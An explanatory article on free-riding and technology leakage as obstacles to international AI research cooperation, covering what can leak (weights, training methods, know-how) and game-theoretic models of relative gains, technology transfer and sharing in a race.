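# Free-riding and technology leakage as obstacles to sharing AI research between nations

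## What free-riding and technology leakage mean in joint AI research

Free-riding and technology leakage are two risks a state takes when it does artificial intelligence (AI) research with other states. Free-riding means enjoying the results of a joint effort while contributing less than one's share. Technology leakage means that knowledge, models or know-how reach a party the owner did not intend to have them, or are put to a use the owner did not agree to. But according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), countries that wall off their research duplicate one another's successes and repeat one another's expensive failures.

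Suppose three states plan a shared AI laboratory: the state with the most advanced AI industry, one of its close allies, and its main rival. Each is to contribute researchers, money and computing power (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), and all three may use the results. The ally could free-ride by promising two hundred researchers, sending sixty, and still receiving the same findings as everyone else, while the leading state makes up the shortfall. Technology could leak through the rival, which may send every researcher it promised and pay on time, but then use the laboratory's training methods in its own military and commercial models. The leading state may fear the rival more than the ally, even though the rival kept its commitments better. A rival can also free-ride by sending second-rate staff, and technology can leak through an ally whose poor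 security allows it to be stolen.

*The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the incentive to free-ride to three conditions: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than its own contribution brings back, and one member's choice hardly affects what the others do. Nations that reason this way may underfund a joint laboratory or never found it. The entry counts the second outcome as a free rider problem even though nobody free-rides, since there is nothing to ride on. A shortage of documented free-riding in AI research would therefore be weak evidence that the problem is small, because fear of free-riding could have stopped the projects in which it would have occurred.

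The conditions may not fit a laboratory of three very well, though. The Encyclopedia quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project would fail if he didn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot reach such an agreement. Three large states can count one another's researchers and stop their own payments, so free-riding should be a milder problem among them than in a worldwide body with a hundred members.

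Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, a study of electronics and telecommunications companies, treat leakage and free-riding as separate hazards: a partner may misappropriate a firm's knowledge, or it may free-ride on the firm's innovative efforts. The loss from free-riding is roughly limited to the extra money and labour that the giver put in, and an auditor has some chance of finding it. The harm from a leak depends on what the recipient goes on to build. It may take years to show, and the giver cannot undo it by leaving the collaboration.

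The remedies for free-riding and leakage also conflict. Checking whether a partner is contributing its best methods requires inspecting them, which the partner would see as a leak. Splitting the work into sealed modules protects secrets but makes it harder to see who is contributing little. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint international safety research programme could cause both problems, by spreading dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses, and by discouraging leading laboratories from doing their own safety research. It recommends dual appointments to keep the laboratories' researchers involved, together with restricted membership and information security. But researchers with dual appointments also bring knowledge of their companies' unpublished methods into the joint programme.

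### What can leak

An AI model learns its behaviour from examples. During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of data and, when the model makes mistakes, adjusts the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The learned numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars; the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

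A rival can read published ideas whether or not it joins the joint laboratory. The author cannot then reclaim them as trade secrets under American law, which excludes information that is generally known or that others can readily find out, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Unpublished training methods are harder to keep secret than they seem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes these "training details" as the algorithmic and engineering methods that developers use in the successive stages of building a model. Someone may be able to explain a useful method in a short conversation, and inspectors cannot search a data centre for an idea. A court can punish the person who took the method but cannot make it secret again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that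 years of private research will widen the gap between public knowledge and the best methods. In that case, a joint project would have more secrets that could leak.

Weights are a file, so their owner can in principle keep them secure. Once they leak, hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those on private machines, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a joint project might publish its weights at that point. A leaked training method may stay useful for longer because the recipient can apply it to the next model.

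A model's capabilities leak through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", without needing the teacher's weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. The teacher's owner can limit or monitor who sends requests, but it cannot withhold the outputs altogether because they are what customers pay for. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it can help a laggard catch up with the leader but cannot directly advance the frontier.

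Chip designs can leak. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint work on checking AI hardware could require deep knowledge of existing chips, which governments may regard as too sensitive to share. But a design is of little use to a partner without factories able to make the chip. The value of most leaked knowledge likewise depends on the partner's absorptive capacity, its ability to understand and use what it receives. The chips themselves are easier to guard than their designs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and an owner that lends a partner time on its machines can later withdraw access.

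People's know-how is the hardest to hold back, because joint research depends on it. Oxley and Sampson list what partners learn from one another: hints about research directions and which ideas are feasible, performance benchmarks, the names of key staff they might hire away, written designs and procedures, and the tacit knowledge in skills and routines. They regard the first three as arguably unavoidable in any research alliance. Know-how can also benefit more than one side. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in 2015 a team at the same laboratory introduced "deep residual nets", a design that greatly advanced AI research everywhere.

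### What different agreements require states to disclose

When governments talk of cooperating on AI, they may mean exchanging safety findings, running a joint project, promising restraint, or sharing access to finished systems. These involve very different amounts of disclosure.

States that exchange safety findings tell one another how AI systems fail and how to prevent it, while each continues to build its own models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but collaborate on aviation safety information, and holds that certain safety advances offer little competitive edge. That is plausible for some findings and wrong for others. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety work by what a rival could gain from them or do with them. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident,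 seemed safer to work on together because they mostly write down what all parties already know. So did research on verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping its promises. Shared research infrastructure and joint testing of models seemed harder to do safely. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, involves information that bears on national security. Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, so sharing them could help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

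A joint project, in which states pool money, people, computing power or findings to do AI research together, needs the most disclosure, because researchers building one model have to show each other how they work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, in which even adversaries could build trust by raising their investments step by step, tit for tat. This is a reasonable answer to free-riding, since the others can stop investing at the next step if one partner doesn't contribute. It does less to prevent leakage, because a partner that leaves keeps whatever it has already learned.

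The members must also decide who gets the finished model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a project among the United States and its allies, sets out two options. Users could send requests directly to the project's model, or a licensed organisation in a member state could receive a copy of the model and serve users there. The second option increases the risk of theft because it creates more copies of the weights.

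In a restraint agreement, states promise not to do certain AI work, but they don't have to share any research. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed regulate models whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. Some proposals combine restraint with a joint project by adding a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may develop models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes giving up resources for a common good from constraining one's own conduct, as in limiting pollution. States can free-ride on this kind of constraint too, since a state that secretly trains a model above the threshold benefits from the restraint of the others.

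Catching that state requires a different kind of disclosure. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that monitoring would intrude on both military and economic secrets. Counting chips reveals less than reading code, although inspectors counting chips may also learn what security systems surround them.

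Countries can share access to finished AI systems without sharing the research behind them. They usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. Users see only the outputs, so the main remaining leakage risk is distillation, in which those outputs are used to train another model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to groups that the market serves badly. Recipients would not owe any research in return, which makes the free-riding complaint much weaker, but they also would not learn to build the systems themselves. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that powerful states could use shared access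 to pressure weaker ones. They distinguish sharing access from sharing money and from sharing development resources, which carries a greater risk of leakage because those resources include information about training algorithms.

### When research is a public good

Outsiders can free-ride on joint research only if the members cannot stop them from using the results. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use the standard classification of goods from economics. A good is non-rivalrous if one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can prevent others from using it. A public good, such as a stable climate, is both. A club good, such as a satellite network, is non-rivalrous but excludable.

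Research findings are non-rivalrous almost by definition, since one state's use of a finding doesn't stop others from using it. Whether outsiders can be excluded depends on whether the finding is published and, if it isn't, whether it stays secret. A published finding is a public good, so any state can free-ride by using it without contributing to the research. An unpublished finding is a club good, available only to members, until a leak makes it public or at least gives it to an outsider. A laboratory that publishes everything has few secrets to lose but gives outsiders little reason to contribute. Keeping all findings secret can make membership worth joining for, but the laboratory must then guard everything it knows. Exclusion works poorly against existing members, because an expelled member loses access to future findings but keeps past ones.

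AI safety does not fit neatly into either category. If a laboratory's work makes a catastrophic accident less likely, every country is safer, including those that paid nothing. The tools that produce this safety can still be excludable. Blomquist and colleagues observe that countries might keep them private to preserve a technological advantage, even though sharing them would make AI safer for all. The computing power, funding and specialists behind the work are both rivalrous and excludable. But in what economists call a "privileged group", a state with enough resources and enough at stake may provide a public good whatever the others do. A leading state that badly wants to avoid an AI accident might pay for safety research and tolerate free-riders, though it would probably not tolerate free-riding on research that also makes a rival's models stronger.

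The leading state's answer to the invitation depends on three questions. The first is whether partners in such projects really do hold back their share, and whether what they learn lets them catch up faster than they would have alone. The second is whether fear of these losses is why states refuse, since a government that cites leakage may be declining for other reasons, such as cost, a wish to be first, or concern for relative gains (what it gains compared with its partner). The third is whether verification, or giving partners benefits without the research behind them, can reduce one of the two losses without increasing the other.

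## Formal models of free-riding and relative gains

A formal model reduces a situation to a few numbers and rules, which makes it easier to see which assumption leads a state to refuse to share. Two states are enough to model free-riding. Suppose each decides whether to contribute one piece of research to a joint laboratory. Contributing lowers a state's own payoff by 6, but the research raises each state's payoff by 4, since both can use it. If both contribute, each gains 8 and loses 6, for a net payoff of 2. If neither does, both get 0. If only one contributes, it gets −2 and its partner gets 4. The table lists state A's payoff first.

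| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

### Why both states withhold, and what changes their minds

State A does better by withholding, whatever B does. If B contributes, A gets 4 by withholding and only 2 by contributing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by contributing. B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if both contributed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because the research costs 6, which is more than it is worth to the state that does it (4) but less than it is worth to the two states together (8). If the cost fell to 3, each state would do the research even if the other withheld.

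The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational members of a large group will not contribute to their common interest unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward that only contributors receive. Small groups are more often "privileged", meaning that one member is willing to provide the shared benefit alone, but the others then tend to leave most of the work to that member.

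Sharing the findings only with states that contribute would help the laboratory, but it may not be enough. Withholding would then be worth 0, so a state that expects its partner to contribute will contribute too and get 2. A state that expects its partner to withhold will still withhold, because it would lose 2 by contributing alone. The members could deal with this by agreeing to refund any contribution unless both pay.

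Enforcement is simpler. Each state could deposit 3 with a third party, which would keep the deposit of any state that withholds. Withholding would then bring 1 if the partner contributes and −3 if it doesn't, while contributing would bring 2 and −2 in the same cases. Any penalty above 2 makes contributing the better choice whatever the partner does, provided that the third party can tell a real contribution from a token one.

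Without an enforcer, states may still cooperate if they expect to meet again. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if neither does. Over three rounds, each side loses 3 with cooperation and 15 without it. Both sides therefore have good reason to want cooperation, but each also needs a reason not to cheat in the current round, which is usually the fear of losing cooperation in later ones.

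In the laboratory example, suppose that each state stops contributing for good once it catches the other withholding. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Contributing every year is worth 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, which equals 2/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 4 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation holds if d is at least 0.5. If the partner needs two years to notice, the cheat collects 4 twice, and d has to be at least about 0.71. Quick detection therefore helps sustain cooperation even when nobody can impose a fine.

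Repetition does little to sustain cooperation when both states know which year is the last. Neither has anything to lose by withholding research that year, so neither can deter withholding the year before by threatening to retaliate, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that a game in which one side can eliminate the other isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the victim gets no second round. A large enough prize for being first might have a similar effect on a research partnership, if the winner no longer needed its partner.

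### Refusing a partner that keeps its promises

Now suppose that nobody cheats. A perfect auditor watches the laboratory, both states contribute in full, and both are better off. The leader may still refuse. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist in the realist tradition, which stresses conflict between states, defended this view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to worry that a partner's larger gain will become a threat. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out the formula that Grieco used:

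U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on the agreement, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between the two gains. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose the leader gains 2 from the joint laboratory and the laggard gains 5, because the laggard learns methods that improve all its other models while the leader already knew most of them. The agreement is worth 2 − 3k to the leader. If k is 0.5, the value is 0.5 and the leader joins. If k is 1, the value is −1 and the leader stays out. In general, the leader joins when k is below V/(W − V), which is 2/3 here.

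The auditor can't help here, because the laggard would gain 5 even if it sent every researcher it promised. Checking contributions solves free-riding because free-riders break their promises. The leader here objects to what the laggard learns when the project works as planned, so it will change its mind only if the laggard learns less, the leader gains more, or the gap becomes less dangerous.

A payment could do this in principle. Each unit that the laggard pays raises the leader's gain by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so with k at 1 the leader would accept in return for a payment of only one third. But the formula treats all gains as interchangeable, and a leader that fears the military use of its methods may feel no safer after being paid for them.

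Concern about the gap also makes ordinary free-riding harder to prevent. In the first example, a state that withholds while its partner contributes gets 4 and its partner gets −2, a gap of 6. With k at 1, that outcome is worth 10 to the withholding state, compared with 2 when both contribute. Repetition then sustains cooperation only if d is at least 0.8, rather than 0.5 when k is 0.

One of the two faults Lieshout found in Grieco's account is that the formula is more lenient than the verbal argument, in which a state refuses to cooperate whenever it expects its partner to gain more. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5. This is positive, so the state should cooperate even though its partner gains more.

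The other fault, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco left out what would happen if the state refused to cooperate. In Lieshout's example, a state that faces destruction by an enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does, however much it dislikes the disparity. Suppose likewise that if the leader refused to join the laboratory, the laggard would gain 3 through its own research and the leader would gain nothing. Refusing is then worth −3k to the leader and joining is worth 2 − 3k, so the leader should join whatever the value of k. A leader that refuses to share because its rival would catch up has to show that the rival would catch up more slowly on its own.

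### When the gap matters

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters less when there are more than two. A rough calculation, not Snidal's own, illustrates this. Suppose the leader compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. If its partner in the laboratory is its only rival, the leader gains 2 while the partner gains 5, and the leader refuses once k exceeds 2/3. If there is a second rival outside the laboratory that gains nothing, the rivals' average gain is 2.5, and the leader refuses only if k exceeds 4. With a third rival that also gains nothing, the average falls below 2, so the leader gains more than the average rival and accepts whatever the value of k.

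A leader that refuses to share technology may also see its rivals cooperate with others. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* argues that competition between the United States and China will probably give developing states more opportunities to obtain technology, all else equal. It compares great powers to firms in an oligopoly, which can compete or collude.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that the assumptions behind Snidal's result avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, contended that the analysis still relied on two inaccurate assumptions.

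Even if the result is right, it may offer little reassurance about AI. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape who cooperates with whom if a few states dominate international politics. If only two states can build frontier models, neither will worry less about its rival because a hundred others can't. A leading state setting up a shared laboratory might invite its ally and leave out its rival.

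The size of k matters as much as the number of rivals. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had assumed different preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws an analogy with economics, where a firm wants profit whether it has many competitors or none, but behaves differently because its circumstances differ. States in Powell's model likewise want only to do well for themselves. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could use it against them by force, but not when fighting would cost too much to be a real option.

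This makes it possible to put a number on k. Suppose the leader doesn't mind the gap in itself, but would lose 5 for each unit of it if war broke out. With a 10% chance of war, the expected loss is 0.5 per unit, which has the same effect as k = 0.5, and the leader joins the laboratory. With a 20% chance, k is in effect 1 and the leader refuses, even though the research and the partner's honesty are the same. On this view, people's answers to surveys about how much they mind a rival's gain should change with the danger of war.

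Peace might not remove the worry entirely. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms in this model also influence how the states settle their disputes, so a partner that turns shared research into military strength could extract concessions without attacking. Grieco thought Powell's model constructive but incomplete, because it ignored other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains.

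### A model of arming and technology transfer

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, apply the same reasoning to technology. Their model has a leader and a laggard with equal resources but unequal technology. The technology is dual-use, so it equally improves a country's ability to produce "guns" (arms) and "butter" (everything people consume). First the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept. Then each country divides its resources between guns and butter, knowing what the other can do.

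With probability p there is peace, and each country consumes its own butter. Otherwise there is conflict, and all the butter goes into a common pool, which the countries divide in proportion to their guns. Camacho and colleagues call p the security of output. A country's expected payoff is

p × (own butter) + (1 − p) × (own share of all guns) × (all butter)

If peace were certain, neither country would make guns, and the leader would have no reason to block a transfer. If conflict is possible, a laggard with better technology can produce more butter, which enlarges the pool, but it also arms more heavily and so takes a bigger share. The leader's decision depends on which effect is larger.

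The table applies their equations to a leader with the technology to produce 24 units in total, when conflict is certain (p = 0).

| Units the laggard can produce | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | All butter | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Until the laggard's technology reaches 8 units, a third of the leader's level, the laggard makes only guns, so every improvement goes into arms and the leader's payoff falls from 16 to 8. Above 8 units, the laggard also makes butter, and the leader's payoff climbs back to 12. In general, the laggard makes only guns when its technology is below (1 − p)/(3 + p) of the leader's. The laggard gains from every improvement, so it always accepts an offer.

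Whether the leader agrees to a transfer therefore depends on the size of the initial gap. If the laggard starts at 1, a complete transfer would raise the two countries' combined payoff from 20 to 24 but cut the leader's from 16 to 12, so the leader blocks it. If the laggard starts at 8, the same transfer raises the leader's payoff from 8 to 12, and the leader agrees. The leader blocks transfers to countries that start below 3, an eighth of its own level, and they stay where they are, which Camacho and colleagues call a low-technology trap.

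Limited absorptive capacity in the laggard makes the leader less willing to share, even though a partner that can use only part of what it learns might seem less threatening. If the laggard can reach only two thirds of the leader's level, or 16 units, the leader's payoff after the transfer is 10, and it blocks transfers to any laggard that starts below about 4.9. If the laggard can reach only a third of the leader's level, the leader never agrees, because the laggard would learn enough to arm itself but not enough to become a producer worth having as a neighbour.

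More secure output makes sharing easier. If the chance of peace rises from zero to one half, both countries arm less, and the dividing line drops from 3 units to about 1.2. But the weakest laggards are worse off when peace becomes more likely, because they produce no butter and live off what they can seize. Camacho and colleagues suggest that backward countries might resist reforms to common security for this reason.

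The model's lesson for AI depends on an assumption about how countries produce civilian goods. Governments worry most about rivals close behind them, and in the main version of the model, the leader is willing to share with such a rival. But when Camacho and colleagues assumed strongly diminishing returns, so that extra skill adds less and less to civilian output, they found that the leader could lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology, however small the gap. Resources also matter, because when conflict is certain, the leader never shares with a laggard that has less than a third of its resources.

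Who objects to sharing also depends on the type of technology. If it improves only civilian production, the leader is always willing to share it, but the laggard may refuse. This is because better civilian technology leads the laggard to arm less and the leader to arm more. A leader might therefore more readily accept a joint project limited to, say, medical uses of AI, if the project could keep its methods from being useful elsewhere.

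In every version of the model, the laggard can catch up with the leader through a transfer but cannot overtake it. The game lasts for a single period, so there is no reward for being first.

### Evidence from patents and sanctions

To test their predictions, Camacho and colleagues measured technology transfer by the number of patents that inventors in one country filed in another from 1995 to 2018. They used sanctions between two countries as a proxy for potential conflict. They had also tried measures of strategic rivalry and military disputes, but these left 75 relevant observations in one case and fewer than 30 in the other. In the main analysis, they classed countries in the upper half of the world distribution of patents as leaders and the rest as laggards. They measured the technological gap as the logarithm of the difference between the two countries' patent counts, and absorptive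 capacity as the logarithm of the laggard's count.

The analysis used a "gravity" regression, a method from trade research that explains flows between pairs of countries, with an estimator (Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood) suited to counts that are often zero. It had 62,176 observations and controlled for trade agreements, patent treaties, anything that affected a source or destination country in a given year, and any permanent feature of a pair.

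Sanctions alone made no clear difference (coefficient −0.029, standard error 0.034). The predicted pattern appeared in patents going from leaders to laggards under sanctions, though the effect of the technological gap was modest. Doubling the gap was associated with about 6% fewer of these patents (coefficient −0.096, standard error 0.018). For a given gap, doubling the laggard's own patent count, the measure of absorptive capacity, was associated with about 17% more (coefficient 0.232, standard error 0.045).

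The result is also somewhat fragile. Before Camacho and colleagues added absorptive capacity to the regression, the coefficient on the gap was only −0.012, and significant only at the 10% level. Both measures come from the same patent counts, so they are hard to separate. The signs did not change when the researchers counted only trade sanctions, or defined leaders by domestic patents or as the world's top ten inventors. When they compared only the top quarter of countries with the bottom quarter, the gap effect fell to −0.050 and the effect of absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant.

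Patents are an imperfect guide to what states fear in a joint AI laboratory. A patent discloses an invention in exchange for legal protection, whereas training methods and model weights are valuable largely because their owners keep them secret. The owners who decide where to file patents are also mostly companies with their own commercial reasons. The paper opens with tensions between the United States and China, but its list of the top ten inventors includes both countries. Both would therefore count as leaders in the main analysis too, so the leader-to-laggard estimates do not cover American patents in China.

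## Formal models of sharing in a race to be first

A prize for being first, which the model of Camacho and colleagues leaves out, changes the decision to share, as a short calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Let p be the leader's chance of being first, V the value of the prize, d the chance that the technology causes a disaster, and D the damage a disaster would do. The leader collects the prize only if it comes first and no disaster happens, so its expected payoff is

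(1 − d)pV − dD

Suppose that sharing research with a rival helps the rival catch up, which lowers the leader's chance of being first from 0.75 to 0.6. Sharing also lets both states take more care, which cuts the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.1. A disaster would do 100 units of damage.

| Value of the prize | Leader's payoff without sharing | Leader's payoff with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 54 − 10 = 44 |
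| 200 | 120 − 20 = 100 | 108 − 10 = 98 |

When the damage is 100, the leader shares if the prize is worth 100 and refuses if it is worth 200. The switch comes at a prize of about 167, five thirds of the damage. If the damage also doubled to 200, the leader would share again, because its payoff would be 88 from sharing and 80 from refusing. A large prize therefore doesn't rule out sharing if the danger is large too.

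The formula leaves out what the leader would suffer if the rival came first. If that loss is L, the leader's payoff falls by (1 − d)(1 − p)L. With the prize at 100, a loss of 25 is enough to cancel the advantage of sharing. If L is 100, the leader gets 20 by keeping its research to itself and only 8 by sharing it. A leader may therefore refuse to share because it fears the rival winning, even if it would have shared had only the prize been at stake.

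### Sharing in return for restraint

The calculation assumed that the rival keeps racing after it receives the research. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain in which the rival stops racing. They took inspiration from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

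Each state in the model has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with a fixed probability, so a laggard can overtake the leader by luck. It can also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. Any discovery may produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries that will take. In every later period, the winner receives a benefit and the loser receives a penalty.

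Ordinary discoveries also have value. In each period, a state receives a payoff of α from a discovery that only it has and α/2 from one that both states have. A leader that shares a discovery therefore gives up half of its payoff from that discovery.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, which keeps its lead over the laggard constant. It doesn't share the final discovery, which wins the race. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard starts doing research, the bargain ends for good and each state goes back to doing whatever research suits it.

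The leader benefits because it is certain to be first. The laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has already tried.

The leader shares knowledge in exchange for the laggard's restraint, which makes the agreement quite different from a joint project. The leader wants the laggard to take results and contribute no research, which would ordinarily be free-riding. The laggard would break the agreement by doing research of its own.

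### How far behind the laggard must be

In the "Hopeless Laggard effect" described by Stafford and Trager, the leader and the laggard reach a deal whenever the laggard is far enough behind. This occurs in their model when ordinary discoveries are worth little. A distant laggard then accepts the bargain or gives up research even without one. The effect can also occur when failures do a lot of harm, because the leader will share even with a hopeless competitor to stop it from causing accidents.

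If ordinary discoveries are worth more, research is worthwhile even without winning, so the laggard keeps going however far behind it is. The leader has little reason to buy off a distant laggard, which is unlikely to win. It has good reason to buy off a close one, but that laggard may prefer to compete. The two can agree only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

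In their numerical example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, while winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. The laggard refuses the deal if it is one discovery behind, both sides accept if it is two behind, and the leader refuses if the laggard is three or more behind.

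When Stafford and Trager reduced the cost of losing from 4 to 1, no deal was possible at any gap. The laggard was now willing to stop whatever the distance, but the leader no longer had enough to lose from a race to make sharing worthwhile. Higher stakes thus helped cooperation, whereas a larger prize prevented it in the opening calculation. The results differ because sharing lowers the leader's chance of being first there, but raises it to certainty in the bargain.

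Diplomats would find it hard to keep the amount of sharing within a window one discovery wide, although the window is wider for some other parameter values. They would also need a way to measure discoveries. Stafford and Trager don't settle on one, but suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A cut-off date is easy to check, but year-old research may be nearly worthless when progress is fast and close to the frontier when it is slow.

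In the model, what the laggard receives doesn't speed up its own later research. But a training method can improve every AI system the recipient builds afterwards, so the deal would be less safe for the leader than it looks in the model. The laggard can also resume research at full speed in the model, however long it has paused. In practice, its best researchers might have left, and the leader would then have less reason to keep sharing.

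### Why paying the laggard to stay out can fail

A leader worried about leakage might prefer to pay its rival money rather than share research. A single large payment doesn't work without an outside enforcer, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Paying in instalments avoids this problem, but the laggard no longer learns from the leader, so each discovery the leader makes widens the gap.

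Suppose a laggard six discoveries behind would give up the race anyway. The leader would then stop paying once its lead reached six. A laggard five behind expects this and prefers to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader anticipates that choice, so it won't pay a laggard five behind either. The same reasoning applies at four, at three, and so on down, so the two states never make the deal.

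Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same. The laggard could resume the race next year with as good a chance as it has today, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager found that if ordinary discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is probably far off, sharing can succeed where payments fail. If discoveries come slowly, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases payments work when sharing does not.

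This result is a problem for a leader that wants to prevent leakage, because sharing the knowledge it would most like to keep is what makes its promise believable. Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could instead give the laggard API access, but they did not model this separately. A laggard that only used the leader's systems would fall further behind in its ability to build them, so its bargaining power would probably fade as it does with cash.

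Another possibility is to shrink the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competitors still race to be first although all of them face the resulting catastrophe. According to the paper, a windfall clause that obliges the winner to share enough of the prize would eliminate this region. Suppose that, in the opening calculation, whichever state wins the prize of 200 must give 10% of it to the other. The leader's payoff is then 94.4 if it shares its research and 92 if it doesn't, so it shares. But the winner would have to pay when it no longer needed anything from the loser.

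### When one side cannot check on the other

The model so far assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. To test how much this matters, Stafford and Trager first let the laggard do research in secret. The laggard can't openly profit from what it finds, because using discoveries that the leader hasn't shared would reveal the secret research. A failure would also reveal it. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. For others, the laggard keeps its word even though the leader can't monitor it, either because secret research is costly and the breakthrough is far off, or because failures are too likely or too damaging.

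They also looked at the reverse case, in which the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader then has to share one discovery at fixed intervals, however much progress it has made. A run of bad luck could leave it with nothing to share, and the laggard, unable to tell bad luck from cheating, would end the deal. The deal can still be worth making if ordinary discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and any one of them is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

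In each test, only one of the two states cannot see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need a way to detect large-scale cheating. They worry less about small-scale cheating, which might even help by making the bargain more attractive to the laggard.

Better detection doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a technology whose progress could end both their businesses, and suggest that the model may also apply to states. A firm that stops can't restart. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. But if it takes too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain to happen eventually.

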